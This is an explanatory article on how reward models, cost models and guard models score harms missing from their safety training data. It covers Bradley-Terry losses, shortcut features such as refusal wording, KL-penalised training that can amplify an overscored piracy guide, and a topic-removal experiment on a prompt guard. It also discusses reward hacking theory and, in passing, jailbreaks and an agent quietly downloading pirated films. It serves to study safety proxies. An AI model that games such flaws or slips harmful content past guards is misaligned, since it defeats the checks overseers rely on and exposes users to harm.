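# How reward models score harms they were not trained on

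## Reward models, harm categories and what "unseen" means

A reward model is a program that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train reward models on human judgements. The number then stands in for those judgements, because paying people to read every answer a language model produces during training would be too expensive. The number can also reflect safety, so an answer that would help someone build a weapon or defraud a pensioner should get a low score.

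People who collect safety judgements usually work from a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as violence, fraud and self-harm, and gather examples for each. No list is complete, so a reward model eventually has to score answers in an unseen category, meaning a kind of harm with no examples in its safety training data. It still produces a score, and nothing about the score shows that it is a guess. If the guess is bad, harmful answers pass or harmless ones get blocked, and any language model trained on the score learns the mistake.

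### How a scorer learns

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply on the helpfulness task, and on the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

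A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores. Write $R(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to question $x$. The probability that people prefer $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the pairwise loss

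$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. If the model has the preferred answer ahead by 2 points, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it has that answer behind by 2, the comparison adds 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the right order.

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the loss unchanged. A purely pairwise score therefore has no natural zero. It ranks one answer above another even when both are terrible, so a higher rank doesn't show that an answer is acceptable.

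Pointwise training supplies the missing zero. Annotators label each answer by itself, with $s=+1$ for harmful and $s=-1$ for harmless, and the scorer learns a number $C(x,y)$ that should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x,y)\big)\big].$$

This is the ordinary loss of a two-class classifier. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines it with the pairwise loss and shows how the two are related. The derivation uses an imaginary answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with $C(x,y_0)=0$. A harmful answer should rank as more harmful than $y_0$, and a harmless one as less harmful. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons gives the pointwise loss. A safety label is thus a comparison with a borderline answer that nobody has to write.

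Both losses are averages over the examples in the training set. An answer about film piracy that is not in the set contributes to neither loss, so training never corrects its score directly. Its score depends on what the model learned from other data.

### Reward models, cost models and guard models

The scorer that Dai and colleagues trained on harmfulness is a cost model, which is a reward model that scores only harm and gives more harmful answers higher scores. They kept it separate from the model that scored helpfulness, because a full answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is both helpful and harmful, and a single scale can't separate the two. A guard model is similar, but it is a classifier that labels a question or an answer safe or unsafe, and developers build it mainly to screen traffic. "Safety proxy" covers all of these, along with any other learned score or label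 used in place of a true judgement of harm.

Developers use the scores in three ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes an answer, the scorer rates it, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, minus a very small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues also used this method, most often with 16 answers. The third use is filtering. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard routine, in which a guard checks the user's prompt and blocks it or passes it on, then does the same with the language model's answer.

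The types of scorer do not correspond one-to-one with the uses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard used both as a filter and as a training reward. The reward is 1 if the guard labels both the policy's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Dai and colleagues used their cost model as a constraint, raising helpfulness while trying to hold the average cost below a limit. Such a limit would make no sense if the cost scores had no meaningful zero.

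The effect of a wrong score depends on how the scorer is used. A filter fails only when the error puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. Best-of-N only needs the candidate answers ranked correctly, so it still works if every score is too high or too low by the same amount. Reinforcement learning is the most sensitive to errors, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever kind of answer the scorer overrates. Much of the direct evidence on unseen harms comes from guards used as filters. It applies only partly to reward models, because a guard with a badly placed threshold may still rank answers correctly.

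### One question, scored twice

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?" In their example, which is an illustration rather than a measured result, a guard trained on violence and illegal tactics, but not on intellectual property violations, classifies the prompt as safe.

Suppose a developer trains a cost model on violence and fraud but not copyright infringement. A user asks how to watch paid films for free, and the policy generates two answers. One explains where to find pirated copies and how to avoid detection. The other recommends the public library's streaming service, a legal site with ads, and a free trial that the user should cancel before being charged.

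The piracy answer contains no weapon, threat or deceived victim, and its tone resembles that of the thousands of friendly how-to answers that annotators marked safe. If the cost model gives it −1.5, which the pointwise formula converts to an 18% probability of harm, the result is a false acceptance, meaning a harmful answer that the safety proxy scores as safe. The library answer mentions payment cards, free trials and getting something for nothing, and in the fraud data such phrases appeared mostly in answers labelled unsafe. If it gets +0.8, a 69% probability of harm, the result is a false rejection, meaning a safe answer scored as harmful. The mentions of the card and the free trial are a spurious feature here, one that correlates with a label in the training data without making an answer safe or unsafe.

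A filter built on these two scores would let the piracy guide through and block the library. Best-of-N would return the guide, and reinforcement learning would teach the policy to write piracy guides.

A scorer can also avoid these errors. Piracy and fraud both involve taking something without paying for it, so a scorer trained on fraud may extend that pattern to films and score both answers correctly. A category's absence from the training data does not by itself determine whether the scorer will make an error, or in which direction.

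False rejections can occur even when no harm category is missing from training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?" In their data, "kill" appears mostly in unsafe prompts, so they designed their prompt guard's training so that this general tendency adds no extra pressure when the word is harmless in context.

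### Four things "unseen" can mean

Researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" for several situations that call for different repairs.

**The topic is missing.** The safety data contain no examples of the harm, as with copyright above. For instance, one test set for guards includes a question from someone who plans to move into an abandoned ski lodge to avoid rent and wants to go unnoticed. The test set labels this criminal planning, but ShieldGemma-9B, a guard from Google, failed to flag it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the miss to the guard's training on only four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. This is a single example, and they did not retrain the guard with the missing category added to see whether that fixed the error.

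A missing entry need not mean that the harm slips through, either. *ProGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for text and images, includes a test with a random half of the categories struck from each taxonomy. General-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force unsafe prompts into the categories that remained. The category was wrong in such cases, but a filter that only needs to know safe from unsafe would still have blocked the prompt. (The test took the entries off the list that the models worked from; it did not take examples out of their training data.)

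**The training data can cover a topic but lack a type of answer to it.** Bai and colleagues had this problem with a reward model. Their crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so conversations got worse, and the data held hardly any examples of a very good reply to someone with bad intentions. The missing examples were of what the team called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. Without them, a flat refusal was enough for an excellent harmlessness score. Early policies also overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who had voiced mild displeasure.

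Guard data can have a similar gap. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that in two training sets, refusal wording in answers to harmful prompts appears almost only with the safe label. Such data contains almost no answers that refuse and then help anyway, yet *CourtGuard* (2026) lists these answers among the sources of disagreement on WildGuard, a widely used moderation benchmark. Similarly, the library answer to the film question would still be new to a scorer trained on plenty of copyright data if every safe answer in that data were a refusal.

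**The written rules did not class it as harm.** In this case, the data may contain many examples of the topic labelled safe. Annotators for Dai and colleagues marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 predefined categories, so anyone following that instruction exactly will mark a fifteenth kind of harm as safe. This is worse than having no data on the topic, because training then pushes the model's scores in the wrong direction instead of just leaving them uncorrected. The ski-lodge case could also belong here, since ShieldGemma's label may be correct by ShieldGemma's own rules.

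Safety rules differ enough between projects to obscure other effects on scores. The Qwen team gave its guard a third label, "controversial", for content that some safety rules forbid and others allow. It then scored the guard twice on the same prompts, counting controversial items first as unsafe and then as safe. It used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags), on a scale from 0 to 100. On the strict Aegis benchmark, counting controversial items as safe lowered the largest guard's score from 91.4 to 76.0. On OpenAI's more permissive benchmark, the same change raised it from 68.8 to 81.3. The guard was equally capable in all four runs, so a low score on another project's benchmark may reflect a disagreement about rules and reveal little about how well a scorer handles new harms.

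**The setting is new.** The harm is familiar but appears in another language or medium. In the Qwen team's tests, WildGuard-7B, a guard from another research group, reached an F1 of 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. Its F1 on answers fell less, from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. The Qwen guard, which had Arabic in its training data, scored 88.4 on the Arabic prompts. A scorer can still work in a new setting. Bai and colleagues ran their reward model on a separate collection of adversarial chats with other bots, and it gave clearly lower scores to the replies that people had marked harmful.

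Moving from written answers to actions is a bigger change than moving to a new language. An AI agent, a language model that can operate software, might respond to "find me something to watch tonight" by downloading a pirated film without ever mentioning piracy in what it writes. A score learned from written answers is not guaranteed to catch this. *StepGuard* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work on guards for the individual steps an agent takes.

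### What pretraining already supplies

"Unseen" refers only to the safety data. Developers hardly ever train a scorer from nothing. They start with a base model, a language model already trained on an enormous quantity of text, and adjust it on comparisons or labels. That text almost certainly included news stories about piracy lawsuits, forum threads on where to find free films, and the terms of service of streaming companies. Few harms that people have written about can be wholly new to such a model, but in an unseen category the scorer lacks a label that ties the topic to a score.

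Some base models have had training beyond pretraining. The Qwen team built its guard from instruction-tuned models, and developers commonly include safety training during instruction tuning. The underlying model can therefore have been trained on a harm category that is missing from the guard's own labels.

Reward models inherit value leanings as well as knowledge from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models favoured words of communion, such as "love" and "friends".

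To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, the team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on a third base, Qwen, differed from both.

Their experiments concern one-word replies about values, and they removed no harm category, so extending the result to unseen harms is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If the base model still affects the scores after 77,000 comparisons, it should affect them at least as strongly on a topic with none. Two scorers with the same safety data and different base models could then disagree about the piracy answer, and inspecting the data and the harm taxonomy would not reveal why. The base model's influence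 also limits any experiment that deletes a category from the safety data, because the researcher can remove the labels but not the text the base model was already trained on.

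## Theory: what the training data leave undetermined, and when it matters

A scorer's output for a harm it was not trained on must come from pretraining and from labels in other categories. The loss functions show how much these sources leave undetermined. The algebra applies to any reward model trained on comparisons, and most of it also applies to cost models and guards.

### No comparisons, no term in the loss

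The pairwise loss has one term for each comparison in the training set $D$. Suppose $D$ contains nothing about copyright. For any reward model $R$, we can build another, $R' = R + g$, where $g$ is zero on everything in $D$ and takes any values on copyright questions. The two models have the same loss. One may rank the library answer from the film example above the piracy guide and the other below it, and the training data give no reason to choose between them. Collecting more fraud comparisons doesn't help directly, since those add no copyright term to the loss. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a finite sample leaves the learning problem underspecified, because vastly more predictors fit the sample than are right about the world.

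A real network can't add an arbitrary $g$, though, because the same weights produce all of its scores. The simplest case to work through is a frozen base model that turns each question and answer into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, with training adjusting only a final layer $w$, so that $R = w\cdot\phi$. Each training step on comparison $i$ adds a positive multiple of the difference $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_w)-\phi(x_i,y_l)$ to $w$. If the layer starts at $w_0$, the gap between two answers $A$ and $B$ to the film question ends up as

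$$R(A)-R(B) = w_0\cdot\delta + \sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(A)-\phi(B),\ \ \alpha_i > 0.$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from pretraining, from the starting weights or from comparisons in other categories. Let $A$ be the library answer and $B$ the piracy guide. If the base model represents the difference between $A$ and $B$ much as it represents the difference between honest advice and a scam script, the products $d_i\cdot\delta$ are positive and the fraud data push the reward model toward scoring $A$ above $B$. If payment cards and free trials dominate the representation, the products may be negative, in which case more fraud data make the ranking error worse.

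Developers usually retrain the whole network, which also changes $\phi$, so the formula is only approximate. It is still consistent with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on identical comparisons differ depending on their base model.

### Why a "safe" threshold has no clear meaning

Pairwise comparisons do not determine the zero point of a reward model's scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Developers normally compare two answers to the same question, so adding a different constant $c(x)$ for each question $x$ also leaves the loss unchanged.

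Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the film question, giving the library answer 3 and the piracy guide 1. It also gives a good answer to a gardening question −2 and a bad one −5. Both pairs are in the right order, but a filter that passes everything above 0 would let the piracy guide through and block the good gardening advice. The pairwise loss would be the same if the film scores were −7 and −9, because the difference between them would still be 2.

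*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes the ambiguity by requiring all the scores to sum to zero. This convention makes the solution unique but adds no information about safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a reward score needs separate calibration before anyone uses it for safety gating. However, calibration requires labelled examples, which an unseen category doesn't have.

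Comparing answers to different questions would fix some of the constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt, and argues that comparing across prompts can improve annotation because the differences in quality tend to be larger and easier to judge. But comparisons fix the relative scores only of answers they link, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) illustrate a related gap with someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't reveal which preference is stronger. Standard training relies on the model's generalisation between comparisons to infer this.

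Shared weights limit how much the constants can vary, so a threshold tuned on known harms may work tolerably on a new one, but the pairwise loss doesn't ensure this. Cost models and guards have an advantage because their pointwise loss fixes a zero point wherever there are labels. In an unseen category, though, their zero point is also an extrapolation.

### Two features that always coincide

The same kind of gap can open inside a category with plenty of data. Suppose a reward model sees only two features of an answer: whether it refuses ($f_1$ is 1 or 0) and whether it is harmless ($f_2$ is 1 or 0). Its score is $R = a f_1 + b f_2$. In the training data every preferred answer is a harmless refusal and every rejected answer is harmful compliance, so each comparison contributes

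$$-\log\sigma(a+b).$$

The training data determine only the sum $a+b$. If training brings the sum to 4, the model predicts a 98% chance that the right answer is preferred in every training pair, however the 4 is split between the two weights. The split matters when the model scores an answer that is harmless but doesn't refuse, like the library answer, or one that opens with a refusal and then gives the piracy instructions.

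| Weight on refusing ($a$) | Weight on harmlessness ($b$) | Gap in training pairs | Score of library answer | Score of refusal followed by piracy guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

An outright piracy guide scores 0 in every row. In the bottom row, the library answer therefore ranks below the guide, even though that row has the same training loss as the row that gets everything right.

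In this toy model, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference $a-b$ stays at its starting value. If both weights start at zero, training ends in the second row, where the fake refusal ties with the good answer.

The result gets worse if refusing is the more conspicuous feature. Suppose the base model represents refusing with the values 0 and 3, while harmlessness stays at 0 and 1. Gradient steps then move the refusal weight three times as fast, and each unit of that weight changes the score three times as much. Refusing accounts for 3.6 of the total gap of 4, and harmlessness for 0.4. The fake refusal therefore scores 3.2 higher than the library answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a 96% predicted preference for it.

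Real networks are more complicated, but they have a known tendency to favour easy features. Maier and colleagues call this shortcut learning and cite an image model that failed to recognise insects on unusual backgrounds because it had associated "insect" with foliage. The algebra shows only that data of this kind can't rule out a reliance on refusal wording, so how heavily actual scorers rely on it has to be measured.

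A comparison between the library answer and the piracy guide adds $-\log\sigma(b)$ to the loss, which rewards weight on harmlessness alone. Comparisons from another category can also help. If the fraud data contain enough safe answers that help without refusing, and the network represents harmlessness similarly across the two topics, what it learns from fraud can transfer to copyright. So a missing category should do more damage when refusing and being harmless also coincide in all the remaining categories.

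### How an average hides the problem

Developers usually check a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it puts in the right order. Suppose a category makes up 1% of the test set, and the model gets 30% of its comparisons right against 96% elsewhere. Overall accuracy is

$$0.99\times 96\% + 0.01\times 30\% = 95.34\%.$$

Accuracy in that category is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, yet this lowers the average by less than 0.7 points. A test of 2,000 comparisons would include 20 from the category, of which the model would get 6 right. Chance alone gives the overall figure a standard error of about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If the test set also lacks the category, the failure doesn't affect the average at all.

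A reward model with low average error on a test may make larger errors when it is used to train a policy, because training changes the mix of answers it scores. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) states in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available policy in true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

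### How a rare harmful answer becomes the usual one

Developers try to limit that movement with a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the trained policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

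where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, so $R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses it to argue that reinforcement learning can amplify an error in the learned reward. (The arbitrary constant $c(x)$ multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and cancels out, so it does no harm here, unlike in a filter.)

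Now let the reference model write the piracy guide 2% of the time. Suppose the reward model scores all the safe answers at 0 and overscores the guide by 1.5, and that $\beta = 0.3$. The guide's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1.5/0.3} = e^5 \approx 148$, so its new probability is

$$\frac{0.02\times 148.4}{0.02\times 148.4 + 0.98} \approx 0.75.$$

The guide makes up one in fifty of the reference model's replies and three in four of the trained policy's. If we generously assume that it deserved a 0 like the other answers, the scorer's average error is 0.03 points over the reference model's answers and 1.13 points over the trained policy's. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.6 would hold the guide to about 20% of the trained policy's replies.

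The 75% figure assumes that the safe answers all have the same score. If their scores instead follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring safe answers take a larger share, leaving the piracy guide with about 43%. With a standard deviation of 1, the guide's share drops to about 1%, below its starting share. An overscored harmful answer is therefore most dangerous on questions where the scorer gives the safe answers similar scores. This may well happen in a category the scorer wasn't trained on, but it isn't guaranteed.

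### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what it would take to rule out such failures. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. An unhackable proxy would be safe to optimize without limit, since raising it could never lower the true reward.

Their central theorem shows that, if the available policies include every way of randomising between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones. This is because expected reward is an average, so small changes in the probabilities of actions can trade a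 little of one outcome for a little of another.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still score the worse of two policies higher. Suppose the true values of the library answer, a flat refusal and the piracy guide are 10, 6 and 0, and the reward model scores them 10, 2 and 0. Every pair is in the right order, so ranking accuracy is 100%. A policy that always refuses has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 2. A policy that gives the library answer 40% of the time and the piracy guide 60% of the time has a true value of only 4, but its proxy score is also 4, so the reward model scores it higher than always refusing.

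With a finite list of permitted policies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. They take this to mean that a reward can leave out details as long as the omitted ones together matter less than any single detail that remains. An omitted harm category might pass that test if it were minor. But a language model samples its answers, so the stricter result is the relevant one.

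The definition is strict, as the team acknowledges. It covers only finite environments and counts pairs of policies that training might never reach, and the team writes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising it yields a policy with lower true reward than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. It is also closer to what a developer worries about. A harm that appears in 2% of the reference policy's answers may barely affect the correlation and still appear in most answers after training.

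### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors matters too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy score as true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can protect true quality. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

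Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produced such answers 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 10 points or more, at a KL of about 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL). A policy that produced errors above a million 0.001% of the time would gain at least as much, at a KL of about 0.0003 nats. Continuing this pattern shrinks the KL towards zero without reducing the gain, and true quality need not improve. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no ceiling, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

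The team then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and also searched for high-scoring strings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. The best string from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the models' errors are also light-tailed.

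Little of this can be applied to an unseen harm, because the reassuring theorem assumes that the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. A scorer that overrates piracy guides violates it because its errors are large specifically on bad answers. The calculation with the 2% answer required only a single error of 1.5 points, not a heavy tail.

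### Errors that do no damage

So far every error has counted against the scorer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is too coarse, and that some wrong scores are harmless or even useful when the score serves to train a policy. Their setting is policy gradient, the standard family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models, in a simplified form with one prompt, a finite set of answers and exact gradients. If the model represents the answers as unrelated to one another, each answer's logit (the raw number that sets its probability) changes at the rate

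$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's current average score. An answer gains from being above average, but in proportion to how often the policy already produces it.

Scoring errors therefore do little harm in two cases. The first is when the wrong score is still below the policy's initial average. Training then generally doesn't make the answer more likely, so it makes little difference whether a bad answer gets −3 or −1. The exception is when the answer is actually the best one available, because training should have made it more likely. The second case is when the policy hardly ever writes the answer. By the equation, an answer that is a hundred times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as long to double in probability.

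Surprisingly, one category of reward error can help training. Suppose a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. Both have above-average rewards, but the mediocre one starts out more likely and its probability grows faster, so the policy concentrates on it and the best answer becomes even rarer. Once nearly all the probability is on one answer, the gradient almost vanishes and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. In their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 let the policy go straight to the best one.

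The same mechanism makes some errors worse than they look. A bad answer with a middling score may never overtake the best answer, but if it is common, it can delay the policy's improvement for a long time.

From this the team built a harm-aware ranking accuracy, where "harm" means damage to training and has nothing to do with harmful content. Ordinary accuracy counts a comparison as correct only if the preferred answer scores above every rejected one. The new measure also counts it as correct if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average on that prompt:

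$$\max_k R(x,y_k^-) < \max\{R(x,y^+),\ \bar R(x)\}.$$

To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models on general-purpose prompts, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the ground truth. The new measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to comparisons with improbable answers did not consistently help. The experiments did not remove any harm category, so they support the general theory but do not directly test how it applies to unseen harms.

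### Does an unseen category meet the conditions?

If a policy already declines to help with piracy and almost never writes a guide, overscoring the guide has little effect in a short training run. This is consistent with the jump from 2% to 75%. That jump describes where training ends up if it runs until nothing more can be gained, whereas Shang and colleagues describe how fast it gets there.

The guarantee for rare answers is also strict. In a simple case, with answer representations of length 1 and a scoring error of 1, it keeps the two policies within 1% of each other for one unit of training time only if the misjudged answers start with a probability below about one in a million. For two units, the threshold is about four in a hundred billion. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so more common harms may also be safe, but 2% is far above both thresholds. A developer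 who omits a harm from the reward model's data may well have omitted it from the policy's earlier safety training too, in which case the harmful answer needn't be rare.

The below-average condition can also hold. A piracy guide that scores −1.5 when the correct score is −6 does no damage if the policy's other answers to the question average 0. The guide in the KL calculation doesn't meet this condition, because its score of 1.5 is far above the average of 0.03.

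False rejections fit the theory less well. On the film question, the library answer is probably the best one available, which is the stated exception to the below-average rule. Suppose the policy mostly refuses, and refusals score 1, the piracy guide 0 and the library answer −1. Harm-aware accuracy counts the comparison between the guide and the library answer as correct, even though the guide scores higher, because the guide is below average. The policy then avoids piracy but keeps refusing a harmless request. A flat refusal may well be the kind of common, mediocre answer that stalls training, so a scorer that underrated refusals might help. The two-feature argument suggests that scorers will more often overrate them.

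These exemptions all apply only to policy-gradient training. A filter has to judge whatever answer it receives, and an answer's rarity in training offers no protection against a user who tries to elicit it. Best-of-N can also select a rare answer without training first making it more likely. An answer with a 2% probability appears at least once in about 28% of 16-sample sets, and the overscored piracy guide is selected whenever it outscores the other candidates.

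## Experiments that remove a harm category from training

The most direct way to learn how a reward model scores an unseen harm is to delete every example of one harm category from a labelled dataset, train the model on the rest, and test it on the deleted category. Researchers then compare the results with those of a second model trained on the full dataset.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a reward model or a cost model, though one may be in an appendix. The nearest evidence comes from guard models, but two papers on cost models do use unfamiliar test data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tests its cost model on held-out jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a language model out of refusing), which are new ways to disguise a request rather than new kinds of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains policies with a reward model and a cost model, then runs the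 policies on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial harmful requests that neither scorer had seen. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers in pairs and mostly judged the trained policies less harmful than the model they started from. That test measured answers instead of scores, and nobody had removed HarmBench's harm categories from the scorers' training data.

The missing experiment, training without one category of harm, looks feasible because Dai and colleagues checked each answer in their dataset against 14 harm categories, including animal abuse. A researcher could delete every answer that annotators flagged for animal abuse, retrain the cost model, and test whether it still ranks cruel answers as more harmful than kind ones. The researcher would have to delete the answers themselves, because just removing animal abuse from the list of harms would relabel some of them as safe.

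### Four topics removed from a prompt guard

Islam and Surdeanu ran a removal experiment on a guard model called LEG. LEG reads the user's prompt but not the answer, labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and marks the words that make it unsafe. The version whose scores appear here has 86 million parameters, making it much smaller than most reward models.

The researchers trained the guard on WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts harmful prompts by topic. They then deleted all training examples for four randomly chosen topics at once, retrained the guard, and compared it with one trained on the full dataset. The labels were the same in both runs, so the guard only had to label prompts from the deleted topics as unsafe.

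The results are F1 scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of each test. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, the paper that introduced the dataset, give the number of test prompts on each topic. If all the test prompts on a topic are harmful, the guard can't raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% and

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the share of prompts that the guard flags. A score of 62.2 then means $r = 45\%$, or 14 of the 31 copyright prompts. All eight scores convert to whole numbers of prompts in this way, which is good evidence that the assumption holds.

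| Topic | F1, full training | F1, topics removed | Flagged, full training | Flagged, topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

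On three of the topics, removing the training data changed the total by at most one prompt. On copyright, the guard went from missing 7 of 31 harmful requests to missing 17. Islam and Surdeanu call the resulting score of 62.2 "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but a guard that misses more than half of the harmful requests is a weak filter. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with so few requests, the true detection rate after removal could plausibly be between 29% and 62%. The paper reports variation across training runs for its main results but not for these figures.

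The conversion also shows that these tests contain no harmless prompts, so they measure false acceptance only. A guard that had learned to call everything unsafe would have scored 100 on all four topics. (Islam and Surdeanu did test harmless prompts with alarming words, but on guards with full training.)

### How far to trust the four results

The transfer to fraud, misinformation and violence may look better than it was. Rao and colleagues wrote most of the harmful prompts with GPT-4, using a template that asked for three requests a language model should refuse and changed only the topic. A guard trained on the remaining topics could therefore have learned GPT-4's way of phrasing harmful requests as well as what makes them harmful. However, the copyright prompts came from the same template, and transfer to them was still poor.

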